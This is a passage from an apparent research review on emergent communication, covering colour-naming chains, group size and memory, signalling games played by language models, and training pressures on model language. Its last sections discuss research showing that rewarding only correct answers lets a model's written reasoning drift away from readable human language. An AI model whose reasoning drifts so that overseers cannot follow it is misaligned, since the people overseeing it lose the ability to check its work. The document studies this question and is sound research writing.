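| Accurate ideas only | 83% | 1,687 | 0.60 |
| Low complexity only | 58% | 381 | 0.99 |
| Best mixture | 72% | 22 | 0.55 |

A random guess would be right half of the time. The networks trained only to succeed at the task did it best, but their words made little sense outside it. The mixture that best matched English gave a weight of 0.98 to accurate ideas, 0.015 to low complexity and 0.005 to the task. These weights do not show how important each pressure is, because the three quantities have different units. Because the researchers chose this mixture for its match with English, the experiment shows that a combination of pressures can produce a fairly human-like vocabulary, but not that networks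 would arrive at this one without help. In Carlsson's experiment, by contrast, nothing in the training referred to the Information Bottleneck or to human colour words.

### Language models name the chips

Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) ran two tests on language models in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*. In the first, they asked 39 models to name the 330 chips using 14 English colour words. The prompt described each chip by three numbers for its red, green and blue content.

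Many models made fewer colour distinctions than English speakers, and some smaller ones produced no coherent categories. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions generally did better. Google's Gemini 2.0 and the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 came closest to English. Meta's Llama 3.3 did less well, even though it has 70 billion weights. A few models produced categories closer to those of Mayoruna, one of the surveyed languages, than to those of English.

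For the second test, the researchers repeated the 2013 experiment with four models that had done well at naming: Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The chains with two to six words began with the same random labels that people had received, and another set had 14 words. The prompt paired sets of three numbers, called only "features", with invented words such as *tovo* and *feglu*, and never mentioned colour. The model then labelled all 330 chips, and a random sample of its answers became the next prompt. This continued for up to 13 generations.

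All four models' vocabularies became more efficient and more like human languages, and they approached the theoretical limit after about four generations. But only Gemini's covered the range of complexity found in human languages, while the other three models' stayed at the simple end. Efficiency alone does not show this difference, because even a vocabulary with one word for everything lies on the limit, as the best vocabulary when β is low.

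Gemini's vocabularies were also more efficient and more like real languages than those of the human chains. Shifting its categories along the range of hues made them significantly worse, but the same test was less conclusive for the other models. In the 14-word chains, the researchers compared the models with a simple program that gave each chip the label of the most similar example. Gemini's vocabularies were better than the program's, and the other models' vocabularies were less human-like.

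Imel and Zaslavsky also ran 20 chains with four smaller models. Nineteen ended with a single word for all colours, and the other ended with two words. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models can do.

### When is transmission enough?

Small networks that learned from one another without communicating produced fairly efficient colour vocabularies, but these were often too simple. Gemma, Llama and Qwen did much the same. People and Gemini kept enough distinctions to match human languages, although they did not have to communicate either. Transmission alone can therefore make colour vocabularies more efficient, but the experiments differed in how many distinctions survived.

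The length of the chains may explain part of the disagreement. Carlsson's networks had up to 250 generations to simplify their vocabularies, while the people and language models had 13. Many of the language models' chains first gained complexity and then slowly lost it while staying near the limit. If this decline continued, Gemini's vocabularies might also become too simple.

The models also differed in how well they used their prompts. In the 14-word condition they had to use 84 examples, and only Gemini retrieved the labels reliably, though only some of the time. A model that can't retrieve the labels reliably passes on fewer distinctions. The prompt also included the model's ten most recent answers, as a rough equivalent of short-term memory, and chains without them collapsed more often.

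A third possibility is that Gemini recognised the colours. Imel and Zaslavsky used invented words and unlabelled features to prevent this, but computers often represent colours as three numbers between 0 and 1, and a model trained on web text has probably seen many such codes next to colour names. Two other results suggest that this familiarity matters. Even the best models did much worse on the English naming test when they received CIELAB coordinates, so the chains used only red, green and blue values. Gemini was also tested on circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. It struggled to form categories when the prompt described the circles as pairs of numbers, but formed compact groups when it saw images. The researchers suggest that the numbers failed because no online text would link them to anything visible.

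Gemini did better than the program that copied the most similar example, so it must have used more than the distances between the numbers. It could have been relying on a general preference for efficient categories or on knowledge of where people draw the lines between colours. Since a chain without communication can reveal what its learners already favour, Gemini's human-like results may partly reflect the human text it learned from. The people who wrote that text had to be understood, so communication may have shaped Gemini's categories before the experiment began.

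Like language models, the other learners had prior exposure to human colour perception: the people in the 2013 chains had human colour vision and spoke English, and Carlsson's networks received coordinates designed to match human vision. A fairer test of Gemini would give it CIELAB coordinates rotated by an arbitrary angle. The distances between colours would still match the differences people see, but the numbers would no longer resemble any familiar colour code. If Gemini's chains still produced human-like vocabularies, a general preference for efficient categories would be enough to explain them. If they produced compact groups with boundaries unlike those of any human language, Gemini's earlier success probably depended on what it had read about colours.

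## How much do group size and memory matter?

In the colour chains, some language models may have passed on fewer distinctions because they had trouble retrieving labels from their prompts. Memory may therefore shape a language regardless of how many examples a learner sees. Group size may matter too, because someone with many partners has more ways of speaking to keep track of. Memory and group size are not among the three pressures, but both could act through them.

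### Groups of four and groups of eight

In *Larger communities create more systematic languages* (2019), Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari compared 12 groups of four people with 12 groups of eight. The 144 participants, all native speakers of Dutch, had to invent a language for scenes in which one of four shapes moved in some direction. Each scene also had its own fill pattern, so people could describe scenes systematically, by shape and direction, or give each one an unrelated name.

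Each group began with made-up names for eight scenes, and each round added three more scenes until there were 23. In every round, partners took turns typing a description and picking the right scene out of eight, and then everyone changed partners. Groups of four and groups of eight both played 14 rounds, so people met each partner at least four times in the smaller groups but only twice in the larger ones.

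Languages became more structured in groups of four and groups of eight, but faster in the groups of eight. By the end, the structure score, a correlation much like TopSim, was 0.11 higher in the larger groups. The languages of all the larger groups developed in a similar way, while some of the smaller groups never developed a system and kept unrelated names. Members of the larger groups understood one another about as well as members of the smaller groups did, although each had seven partners to agree with instead of three.

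Raviv and colleagues attribute the difference to memory. A person with three partners can remember the names that each of them uses, but with seven partners there are too many to remember, so people come to prefer names that follow a rule. To support this, the researchers found that structure rose more after rounds in which people had used more varied names for the same scene. It also rose more when partners had met less often, but this effect was no longer significant once the analysis included the variety of names.

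The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect of group size. Nobody tested the participants' memory. The variety score adds up the differences between the names for a scene, so it tends to rise with the number of people naming it and may partly measure group size itself. Raviv and colleagues also mention earlier studies in which hearing several speakers made no difference to people learning a language alone. *Speaker Input Variability Does Not Explain Why Larger Populations Have Simpler Languages* rejects the explanation in its title. The findings may be compatible, because a lone learner can settle on any variant, while a person with seven partners has to be understood by all of them.

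### Do larger communities have simpler grammars?

Lupyan and Dale (2010), in *Language Structure Is Partly Determined by Social Structure*, compared more than 2,000 languages using a database of grammatical features. Languages with more speakers tended to have simpler inflection, including simpler case systems and verb conjugations. They argue that widely spoken languages have more adult learners, who find complicated endings difficult, so the endings gradually disappear. This is called the linguistic niche hypothesis.

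Their analysis used the number of speakers as a stand-in for the share of adult learners. Koplenig (2019), in *Language structure is influenced by the number of speakers*, tested that share more directly in 2,143 languages and found that it did not predict complexity once the analysis took the number of speakers into account. The number of speakers was still related to complexity, mainly when complexity was measured by how hard it is to predict the next character in a text. Koplenig reaffirmed the result about non-native speakers in *Still No Evidence for an Effect of the Proportion of Non-Native Speakers*.

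Even the link with the number of speakers is doubtful, because related languages are not independent evidence. If 50 languages inherited their many endings from one ancestor, they amount to little more than one case. Shcherbakova, Michaelis and colleagues (2023), in *Societies of strangers do not speak less complex languages*, adjusted for the ancestry and location of 1,291 languages. They scored how far each language relies on prefixes and suffixes rather than separate words, and how many distinctions its grammar requires. Māori, for example, has different words for "we" depending on whether it includes the listener.

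Ancestry explained 92% of the variation in the first score and 68% in the second. After the adjustment, languages with more speakers did not have simpler grammars on either score, and the few remaining links were weak and in the opposite direction. When the researchers reanalysed Lupyan and Dale's data, the relationship was close to zero (−0.02), and it disappeared when they left out languages with little recorded information. *Assessing the Role of Socio-Demographic Triggers on Kolmogorov-Based Complexity* similarly reports that most social factors had no significant effect in spoken varieties of English.

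These surveys measure something different from the experiment with groups of four and eight, so they do not refute it. A language can have many endings and use all of them regularly. If the parts of words that indicated direction in the experiment count as suffixes, the larger groups' languages might even score as more complex on Shcherbakova and colleagues' scale. Shcherbakova and colleagues suggest that future studies measure how far languages depart from having one form for each meaning, which would be a closer test of the experiment's finding.

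The experiment also involved new languages, while most languages in the surveys inherited their grammar. Raviv and colleagues cite a comparison of two young sign languages, in which the larger community developed the more systematic one. Size may not be the cause of that difference, since Kirby and Tamariz attribute a similar one to whom the children learned from.

### Networks that learn at different speeds

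Larger groups of neural networks do not develop more structured codes by default. Galke and Raviv report that a 2022 study by Chaabouni and colleagues found no consistent advantage of population size for generalisation or ease of learning. In *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) varied the population from two senders and two receivers to 20 of each, pairing them at random in every round. Larger populations did not show higher TopSim, closer agreement between senders or better performance on unseen objects.

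Rita and colleagues suspected that the agents were too alike, because they all had the same training schedule, so they varied the probability that an agent would update its weights after a round. Galke and Raviv describe this as giving agents different learning rates, but it changed how often the agents updated their weights rather than the size of each update.

With two senders and two receivers, the ratio of the senders' learning speed to the receivers' mattered, but absolute speed hardly did. When senders updated more often than receivers, the codes were more compositional and the senders settled on nearly the same language. When receivers updated more often, the results were worse. A fast receiver learns whatever the sender says, so any code with a separate message for each object will work. A slow receiver hardly changes while the sender looks for messages that succeed, so the sender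 has to adapt. Rita and colleagues suggest that this favours codes that are easy to teach, as in Li and Bowling's experiment, where senders kept meeting untrained receivers.

The researchers then gave every agent its own random training speed. Increasing the population from two to 20 senders and receivers raised TopSim by 22% on average and halved its variation between runs. But the largest populations scored below the best result with two senders and two receivers, so the gain may not come from the number of agents itself. A larger population is more likely to include very slow receivers, and its mix of speeds varies less from run to run. Rita and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what training speed corresponds to in people.

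### Agents that both speak and listen

Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, found a mathematical reason why size alone does so little. In the usual set-up, every receiver trains with every sender. After hearing message *m*, the best possible receiver gives object *x* the probability

ρ(*x* | *m*) = π(*m* | *x*) *p*(*x*) / Σ_*y* π(*m* | *y*) *p*(*y*)

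where *p*(*x*) is how often *x* comes up and π(*m* | *x*) is the probability of the message for that object, averaged over all senders. This is Bayes' rule applied to a single average sender. Every receiver learns the same thing, and the number of agents drops out of what training rewards.

If one sender calls the red circle *aa* and another calls it *bb*, a receiver that trains with both learns that either word means the red circle, so neither sender has a reason to change. The receiver has trouble only if the senders use the same word for different objects. With 20 symbols and ten positions there are about 10¹³ possible messages, so senders can easily avoid this without agreeing on a language.

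In laboratory groups of people, everyone both speaks and listens. Michel and colleagues imitated this by pairing each sender with a receiver to form one agent and training each receiver only on its own sender's messages. Senders still earned rewards when other agents' receivers understood them. In the example, the second agent's receiver now knows only *bb*, so the first agent earns little by saying *aa* to it. The two agents earn more if their languages become more alike.

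With this change, populations of 20 agents had a TopSim about 0.10 higher than populations of five. Under the usual training, populations of three and 20 both scored about 0.30. When receivers trained with other agents' senders even 10% of the time, TopSim fell.

The change also helped agents that had never trained together. The researchers arranged 20 agents in a ring, where each trained only with its immediate neighbours, and then tested them with other partners.

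| Accuracy | Usual training | Receiver trained only on its own sender |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, familiar partners | 97% | 99.8% |
| Photographs, new partners | 5% | 96% |
| Artificial objects, familiar partners | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Artificial objects, new partners | 8% | 40% |

The new rule left the size of the networks' memory unchanged but acted like a memory limit, because no receiver could learn a second agent's language. Galke and Raviv point out that ordinary networks have enough capacity to store a different code for every partner, which removes a reason to share one. Making the networks much smaller is impractical because networks need spare capacity to train well.

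Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, linked the two roles more closely by using the same weights for speaking and listening. Listeners also learned to imitate speakers. In populations of ten whose agents alternated roles, two agents describing the same photograph of a face chose the same symbol 83% of the time, compared with 14% when half of the agents only spoke and half only listened. In a game with photographs of everyday scenes, agreement among agents that alternated roles was 91% to 92% in populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Messages had only one symbol, so the experiment could not test whether larger populations develop more compositional codes.

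### Five kinds of memory for language models

Researchers can control a language model's memory more precisely by changing what its prompt contains. Talebirad and colleagues had two copies of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, name eight objects over 200 rounds. In all five designs, the agents could see their last 20 rounds, and four designs added a lasting record. The table shows the last 50 rounds of games with 27 possible messages, averaged over three runs. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

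| Added memory | Accuracy | TopSim | Objects that share a message with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 0.35 | 75% |
| Private notebook, rewritten every round | 65% | 0.00 | 25% |
| Private list of ten entries | 53% | 0.18 | 63% |
| Private list plus a general note | 46% | 0.12 | 46% |
| Public table of successful messages | 83% | 0.00 | 25% |

The public table, which the game program compiled and both agents could read, worked best. The agents could look up each message in it, so they did not need reusable parts. Agents without added memory had the highest TopSim, but this is poor evidence of a compositional code. A language with only two words, one for red objects and one for blue, would have a TopSim of 0.47 in this game, because objects that share a word also share a feature.

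The private notebook gave no advantage with 27 possible messages, but with 25 it raised accuracy from 75% to 87%. The 25 messages were two symbols long and drew on five symbols, while the 27 were three symbols long and drew on three, and the models had more trouble coordinating on longer messages. With exactly eight messages for the eight objects, accuracy was 54% with or without a notebook. Agents rarely recovered from an early clash because they had no spare message to switch to.

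A longer history did not make up for the lack of a notebook. With 64 possible messages, agents without a notebook reached 52% whether they saw 20 rounds or 40, while agents with a notebook reached 94% seeing only the last ten rounds. However, each figure comes from a single run.

Lasting memory also caused problems. The private lists filled up with old and conflicting entries, and by round 30 the general notes mostly repeated the game's instructions. Some senders with notebooks reassigned messages to different objects late in the game, which made the receivers' notes wrong. Most settings outside the table had only one run, so small differences between designs mean little.

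Few of these agents developed a compositional code, probably because eight objects are easy to name individually. In Anand and colleagues' game, which had 4,096 objects, models that could see only 19 rounds did develop one. A memory limit favours a compositional code only when learners have more to remember than they can hold.

### Is memory a separate pressure?

Galke and Raviv list memory constraints separately from learnability, which makes sense because limited memory differs from limited exposure. The GPT-5.4-mini agents all played 200 rounds and learned the right answer after each one, yet their success depended on what they could retain. The members of Raviv's groups eventually encountered all 23 scenes, and no newcomers joined them.

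Limited memory and limited exposure affect a language in the same way. A learner can't use an irregular word they have forgotten or never heard, but in either case they can rebuild a regular word from other words. Memory limits are therefore better understood as part of learnability than as a fourth pressure, provided that learning includes what experienced speakers do to keep up with their partners. Group size changes how much people have to remember and how many partners have to understand them, so it is not a separate pressure either.

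An experimenter could separate these two effects by comparing groups of four and eight again, this time giving half of the groups a written record of every name their partners had used. If the larger groups with a record were no more systematic than the smaller ones, memory would explain the original result. If they were still more systematic, the need to be understood by more people would be the better explanation.

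## What languages do language models make when they play the same game as people?

People have to remember a new vocabulary, but a language model can have all of it in its prompt. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Tom Kouwenhoven, Max Peeperkorn, Roy de Kleijn and Tessa Verhoef gave the same artificial language and game to people and to Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. They compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of copies of the model, and 15 pairs made up of a person and the model. The model pairs came from an earlier study, *Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2024).

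### The game

The players had to name 27 items, each showing one, two or three copies of one of three shapes in one of three colours. The researchers gave every item a random label of two to four syllables, such as *watopo* or *pikuku*, so the starting language was holistic. Players learned the labels of 15 items and did not see the other 12 until the final test.

People practised the 15 items and their labels in two passes, then typed the labels from memory. Next, the partners played four rounds of 30 turns. In each turn, one partner named an item and the other picked it out from four candidates. Each partner named all 15 items once per round. At the end, each partner labelled all 27 items alone.

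The model received the items as text instead of pictures. Each line of its prompt gave an item's shape, colour, number and word, and the last line stopped where the answer should go. To make the model choose between candidates, the researchers completed the line with each one and took the one the model gave the highest probability. During the game, they also told the model in the prompt that communicative success was important, and marked the outcomes of earlier exchanges with a 1 or a 0.

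Before the game, the model picked the right label 97.3% of the time, compared with 47.0% for people. This is poor evidence of learning, because the prompt still listed each item with its label and the model only had to find the matching line. People had to answer from memory. When the model had to write the label instead of choosing it, it matched the original exactly only 45.3% of the time, even with the answer in the prompt, compared with 10.4% for people.

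### People, models and mixed pairs

| | Two people | Two models | Person and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right item picked | 52% in the first round, 80% in the last | about 70% in the first round, about 75% later | 66%, improving over the rounds |
| Different labels for the 27 items | 84% (about 23) | 62% (about 17) | closer to people |
| Label length | shorter | longer | closer to people |
| Order of word parts | flexible | more fixed | closer to people |

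The model pairs coordinated in the first round and did not improve significantly after that. Two copies of the same model probably fill gaps in a word list in similar ways, which would give them an initial advantage over two strangers. The human pairs coordinated less well than the models at first but better by the end. They quickly replaced most of the labels they had learned, keeping only fragments, and some repeated a word to show number, so that *pufepufe* meant two green shapes.

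The mixed pairs ended with the lowest success of the three groups, but their languages looked more like people's than models'. The researchers conclude that the model was the more flexible partner. Part of the resemblance may arise simply because every mixed pair included a person. The researchers told all 15 people that their partner was human, and nine believed it.

The final labels from one model pair show what the models' languages were like. This pair had the highest TopSim of the 15.

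| | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 1 | *sutusu* (green), *sunusi* (blue), *sutisu* (orange) | *sutupepi* (green), *sunupepi* (blue, orange) | *sutupitite* (green, orange), *sunupitite* (blue) |
| Shape 2 | *ginisu* (green, blue), *ginusu* (orange) | *ginupepi* | *ginupitite* |
| Shape 3 | *wipisu* | *wipupepi* | *wipipitite* (blue, orange), *wipupitite* (green) |

The beginning of each word gives the shape and the ending gives the number, so the language is largely compositional. But it has only 15 words for 27 items, because the words mostly no longer mark colour. The labels are also long. *Sutupitite* has ten letters, while the longest in the starting language had eight.

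Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models stopped distinguishing colours because colour was the middle feature on each line, and models use information in the middle of a prompt less reliably than information at the beginning or end. Changing the order of the features would test this. People also stopped distinguishing colours in the unfiltered chains of 2008, so position in the prompt may not be the only reason.

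### Why did the models reuse words?

One explanation in *Shaping Shared Languages* is that the instruction to communicate successfully was too weak. The model's weights did not change during the game, so a failed exchange affected it only through the 0 in the prompt. An ambiguous word also earned a 1 whenever the receiver happened to pick the right item.

Another is that the distractors were too easy. Suppose two of the 15 items share a word and the three distractors come at random from the other 14 items. The second item is among them 3/14 of the time, or 21%, and the receiver then still has an even chance of being right. The ambiguous word therefore succeeds

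1 − (3/14 × 1/2) ≈ 89%

of the time. The receivers in Talebirad and colleagues' game similarly relied on the candidates to make up for ambiguous messages. The data also suggest that ambiguity was cheap. Among the model pairs, a drop in the share of distinct labels from the human level to the model level went with a loss of only about seven percentage points in success. But people faced equally easy distractors and kept more distinct words, so the distractors only explain why the models could afford ambiguity.

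The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, may also have affected the languages. It splits invented labels but usually leaves common words such as *blue* whole, so the model received the features and the parts of words already separated and only had to link them, whereas people had to find the parts themselves. This could help explain why the models' languages were regular, but it doesn't obviously explain why a model would use the same word for two items.

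The earlier study offers a better explanation. It used greedy decoding, in which the model always produces the most probable next token. Once a word appears twice in the list, it becomes more probable as the answer for a third item, and each repetition makes another more likely.

The design probably strengthened this effect. During the game and the final test, the researchers removed the current item's line from the prompt, so the model had to work out the word from the lines for all the other items. Copying the word for a similar item was an easy way to do this. A person, by contrast, could remember having just called two blue shapes *ginupepi*. Keeping the current item's line in the prompt would show how much of the ambiguity came from the design.

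### Chains of models

In the 2015 experiment with people, languages became compositional when they were both passed on to new learners and used to communicate. Kouwenhoven and colleagues combined the same two pressures in six chains of model pairs, each lasting eight generations. Each new pair learned some of the labels from the previous pair's final test, taken from whichever partner's language had the higher TopSim.

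The languages became much easier for the models to reproduce after a single generation, as they did with people. But communicative success did not improve, and the labels grew longer. The share of distinct labels fell from 71% to 52% (from about 19 labels to 14), though with only six chains the evidence for this fall is weak (*p* = 0.046). TopSim did not rise significantly, even though the researchers selected for it in every generation.

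The chains therefore moved some way towards a degenerate language, even though the models had to communicate. The languages probably became easier to learn partly because they had fewer words. Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute the long, ambiguous labels to the lack of pressure on memory, since the prompts never filled the 8,200 tokens that Llama 3 could read at once. This explains the length well, because nothing made long labels harder to keep, but it is less convincing for the ambiguity. A learner who can store 27 words without difficulty has less reason to merge them, and the people who kept 12 random labels throughout the 2015 experiment did not merge theirs.

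### Two different models

Copies of one model may communicate successfully only because they are alike. Anand and colleagues avoided this by using GLM-5 from Z.ai as the sender and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the receiver, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote their instructions. Every symbol was a single token and all messages had the same length, so neither the tokeniser nor production effort could affect the code.

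In the easier game, with eight candidates, the pair correctly identified 90.6% of the objects that had never come up in play. Guessing would give 12.5%. The fairer baseline is 58.9%, which a receiver could reach without knowing the code by noticing that repeated letters produce repeated groups of symbols.

In the harder game, where the message had too few symbols to spell out each letter separately, the pair at first succeeded only 11.2% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. This was partly because the sender's instructions gave 124 of the 216 objects a message that also stood for another object. Such ambiguous messages could still earn a reward by luck. The receiver also had too few successes to learn from. It saw the last 19 rounds, which contained 1.17 successes on average, and working out the rule usually takes about three. When the researchers gave the receiver the sender's rule,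 it was right 96.8% of the time, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule.

A penalty for reusing a message helped the sender in four of seven attempts, leaving only about four or five objects with shared messages. In one failed attempt, the first rewrite of the sender's instructions contained a correct rule. But the receiver had not learned it yet, so every message scored zero, and the next rewrite banned the rule.

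Anand and colleagues then kept the successful rounds in the receiver's view and optimised its instructions. One of ten runs reached 87.8% on new objects, while the other nine averaged 14.1%. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the instructions instead, all four runs succeeded, averaging 87.3%. Whether the players found a shared code therefore depended heavily on the model that revised the instructions, as well as on the players themselves.

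As with the filter in the 2008 chains, the researchers had to use the penalty to act against ambiguity directly. A reward for success was too weak a signal, at least while the receiver was still guessing.

### Long messages

Newer models than Llama 3 are also wordy when they play in ordinary English. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs described ten abstract figures to each other over 50 turns. Human pairs cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6 as their accuracy rose from 81% to 93%. Pairs of OpenAI's GPT-5 improved more in accuracy, from 56% to 99%, but their descriptions only went from 58 words to 56. The models' prompts could include everything said so far, so they could repeat a long description as easily as a short one.

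In Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, GPT-5 pairs used about 129 words per round and people about 21. Models that had never played together described the same shape as similarly as actual partners did, so the shared vocabulary seems to come from the model rather than from an agreement between players. However, the models' games averaged only 20 rounds with 20 pieces, compared with 78 for people, which left the models little time to build shared habits.

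Longer messages do not guarantee accuracy. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), pairs of GPT-5.2 models described 12 baskets in each of four rounds. They used about three times as many words as people, and their accuracy fell from 92% to 77%, partly because they sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. Models scored near-perfectly in Jones and colleagues' study, but Zeng and colleagues had turned off the model's reasoning, the text it writes to work through a problem before answering. With reasoning on, accuracy in the last round was between 92% and 100%, but they ran only one or two games per setting.

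When Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use short descriptions of what each figure resembled, such as "leaping dancer", its messages to people became as short as those people sent each other. Human-model pairs were still significantly less accurate than human pairs, perhaps because the person and the model saw different likenesses in the same figure.

Penalizing length does change what models do. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, had Google's Gemma 3 produce four descriptions of each image and trained it to prefer the shortest one that a listener model understood. When the trained model described photographs to people, its messages became 41% shorter over the course of a game, while success rose by 16%. Training on success alone made messages 7% longer, and training on length alone made them short but harder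 to understand. Untrained models therefore write long messages because nothing penalizes length, rather than because they are unable to be brief.

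## Which of these pressures do language models meet in training?

Gemma 3 learned to be brief from rewards used in an experiment. Ordinarily, the pressures on a model depend on the stage of training.

| Stage | What the training rewards | Where the signal comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | predicting the next token of human text | the corpus |
| Instruction examples | predicting a response that a person wrote | the examples |
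| Human ratings | responses like the ones people preferred | a network that predicts raters' choices |
| Checkable answers | a correct final answer | a program that checks only the answer |
| Length penalty | fewer tokens | a token count |

### Prediction without a partner

During pre-training, a model lowers its loss by giving high probability to whatever token comes next, so it does best by matching the proportions in its data. If writers use *bus* nine times out of ten and *omnibus* once, the loss is lowest when the model predicts them in the same ratio. The objective does not reward the model for being understood or for using shorter words. Galke and Raviv point out that the data also determine when a model stops, because the marker that ends a text is one more token to predict. The people who wrote the corpus wanted to be understood and to save effort, so the model learns the results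 of those pressures without being under them. Training on example conversations uses the same objective, with the model completing exchanges that people wrote rather than taking part in them.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, put a mathematical limit on what a reader can recover from words alone. They split the reader's uncertainty about the speaker's meaning into two parts:

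*H*(*M* | *U*) = *H*(*M* | *U*, *C*) + *I*(*M*; *C* | *U*)

Here *M* is the intended meaning, *U* the utterance and *C* the context. The left side is the uncertainty that remains after reading the utterance. The right side is the sum of the uncertainty that remains even with the context and the information that only the context supplies. In an example borrowed from Wittgenstein, a builder shouts "Slab!", meaning that someone should bring one. Suppose the shout could equally well mean that someone should bring, remove, measure or avoid the slab. Someone who knows only the word faces two bits of uncertainty and can be right at most 25% of the time, however much text they have read. A workmate who can see the site may have no doubt.

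The limit is probably less severe for longer texts, because they supply much of their own context. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as part of *C*, and a language model usually has that conversation in its prompt. Their broader point still holds for pre-training, where the model gets no information about whether anyone understood what a writer meant.

Galke and Raviv count learnability among the pressures on language models because neural networks tend to find simple solutions first. They cite a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, in which models picked up grammar early in training. When the researchers suppressed grammar at first, the models learned other strategies and did not return to grammar after the restriction ended. This tendency is better described as an inductive bias than as a pressure on the language, because the corpus stays the same however hard a model finds it.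 Learning can reshape the language only when one model's output becomes training data for another.

### Raters as listeners

Galke and Raviv wrote in 2024 that developers optimise language models for successful communication only when training them on human ratings. Cheng and Cotterell describe ratings as a signal about communicative success that raw text lacks. But unlike the receiver in a signalling game, a rater has no target to find, so there is no definite test of whether the message worked. The rater may be judging accuracy, tone or thoroughness, and can prefer a response even after misunderstanding part of it.

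Raters also have little reason to object to long responses. Galke and Raviv cite early work by Singhal and colleagues, which found that raters judged longer responses more helpful, so training on their ratings made models wordier. The sender in Chaabouni and colleagues' game was not penalized for length either, and its messages drifted towards the maximum length allowed. The finding about raters reflects training practice in the early 2020s, and developers can counteract the preference for length by giving raters different instructions or penalizing long responses.

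### A right answer in any words

When a program can check the answer, developers can train a model without any rater. The model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer and earns a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward on a question *x* with the correct answer *y* is

Σ_*z* π(*z* | *x*) × π(*y* | *x*, *z*)

where the sum runs over every reasoning text *z* that the model might write, and π is the probability the model gives to each text or answer. The wording of *z* matters only through the answer that follows it.

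*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives an example from a small Llama model trained in this way. The question was how much a man pays to have his dog groomed, given a price of $100 and a 30% discount. The model wrote "The cost of the dog is $100", subtracted the discount and correctly answered $70. It used "the cost of the dog" to mean the cost of the grooming, but received the same reward as it would have for a clear explanation.

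The model still uses its own reasoning to produce the answer. Sullivan and Koller confirmed this by replacing a model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length from another problem. In the models trained on answers, this lowered the probability of the original answer by 0.34 to 0.92, depending on the model and the training run. The reasoning therefore has to work for the model that wrote it, but nobody else needs to be able to follow it. Similarly, the pairs of communicating agents whose awkward codes were hard for newcomers to learn only needed to understand each other.

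### Does reward force language to drift?

Language drift is movement of a trained model's language away from ordinary human usage. Sullivan and Koller measure it as

LD(π) = average over questions *x* of Σ *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) × log [*P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) / π(*z*, *y* | *x*)]

where *P* is the probability that people would write the reasoning *z* followed by the answer *y*, and the sum runs over all such pairs. It is the extra surprise of someone who uses the model to predict what people write. If people phrase a step one way 90% of the time and another way 10% of the time, a model that uses each phrasing half of the time has a drift of 0.53 bits. A model that never uses one of the phrasings has infinite drift. Nobody can calculate *P* for real language, so the definition is useful for proofs rather than measurement.

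Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has no upper limit when the reward depends only on answers. Their proof uses a hypothetical model that always writes the reasoning people are least likely to write and then gives the correct answer. Mixing more of this model into the original one never lowers the reward but increases drift without limit.

Supervised training on worked solutions has a limit, because a model that gives tiny probabilities to its training examples has a high loss. The proof assumes that the examples come from a distribution that gives every possible text a nonzero probability. The limit is finite but could be large.

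According to a further theorem, loosening any cap on drift raises the maximum possible reward. Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers cannot keep reasoning readable without giving up performance on difficult new tasks.

The theorems do not prove that reasoning must become illegible. The first shows what the reward permits, not what training will do, and Sullivan and Koller cite evidence that this kind of training tends to find solutions close to the original model. The theorem about caps uses a measure that counts changes in the answers as well as in the reasoning. If people answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, a model that answers more accurately would register as different from them even if its reasoning read exactly like theirs.

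| Model's error rate | Drift (bits) |
|---|---|
| 10%, the same as people | 0 |
| 1% | 0.21 |
| 0.1% | 0.53 |
| one in a million | 1.52 |
| never wrong | infinite |

The reasoning is the same in every row, yet drift grows without limit as the errors disappear. Sullivan and Koller concede that changes in the answers alone can produce their result. They reply that on a task most people get wrong, people's reasoning is mostly wrong too, so a model that kept that reasoning but gave correct answers would have changed what the reasoning means. However, the model could write the sound argument that a few people write, every time. Its drift would be large because it no longer reproduced people's mistakes, but anyone could follow its argument.

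The theorem also does not determine how much a given cap reduces the reward. In the table, a drift of 0.21 bits is enough for the model to gain nine of the ten possible percentage points. Sullivan and Koller did not test this theorem experimentally.

### Three small models

Their experiments address the narrower question of when training on answers makes reasoning harder to follow. They trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, either by rewarding correct answers or by supervised training on worked solutions. They ran each combination of model and training method five times.

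To measure legibility, they cut each reasoning text off at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through. Three other small language models then guessed the original model's answer without seeing the question. In a second test, the readers were models from the other four runs of the same kind. In the table, a negative gap means reasoning was harder to follow after training on answers than after training on worked solutions.

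| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Correct after training on answers | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Correct after training on worked solutions | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility gap, outside readers | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility gap, readers from the other runs | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

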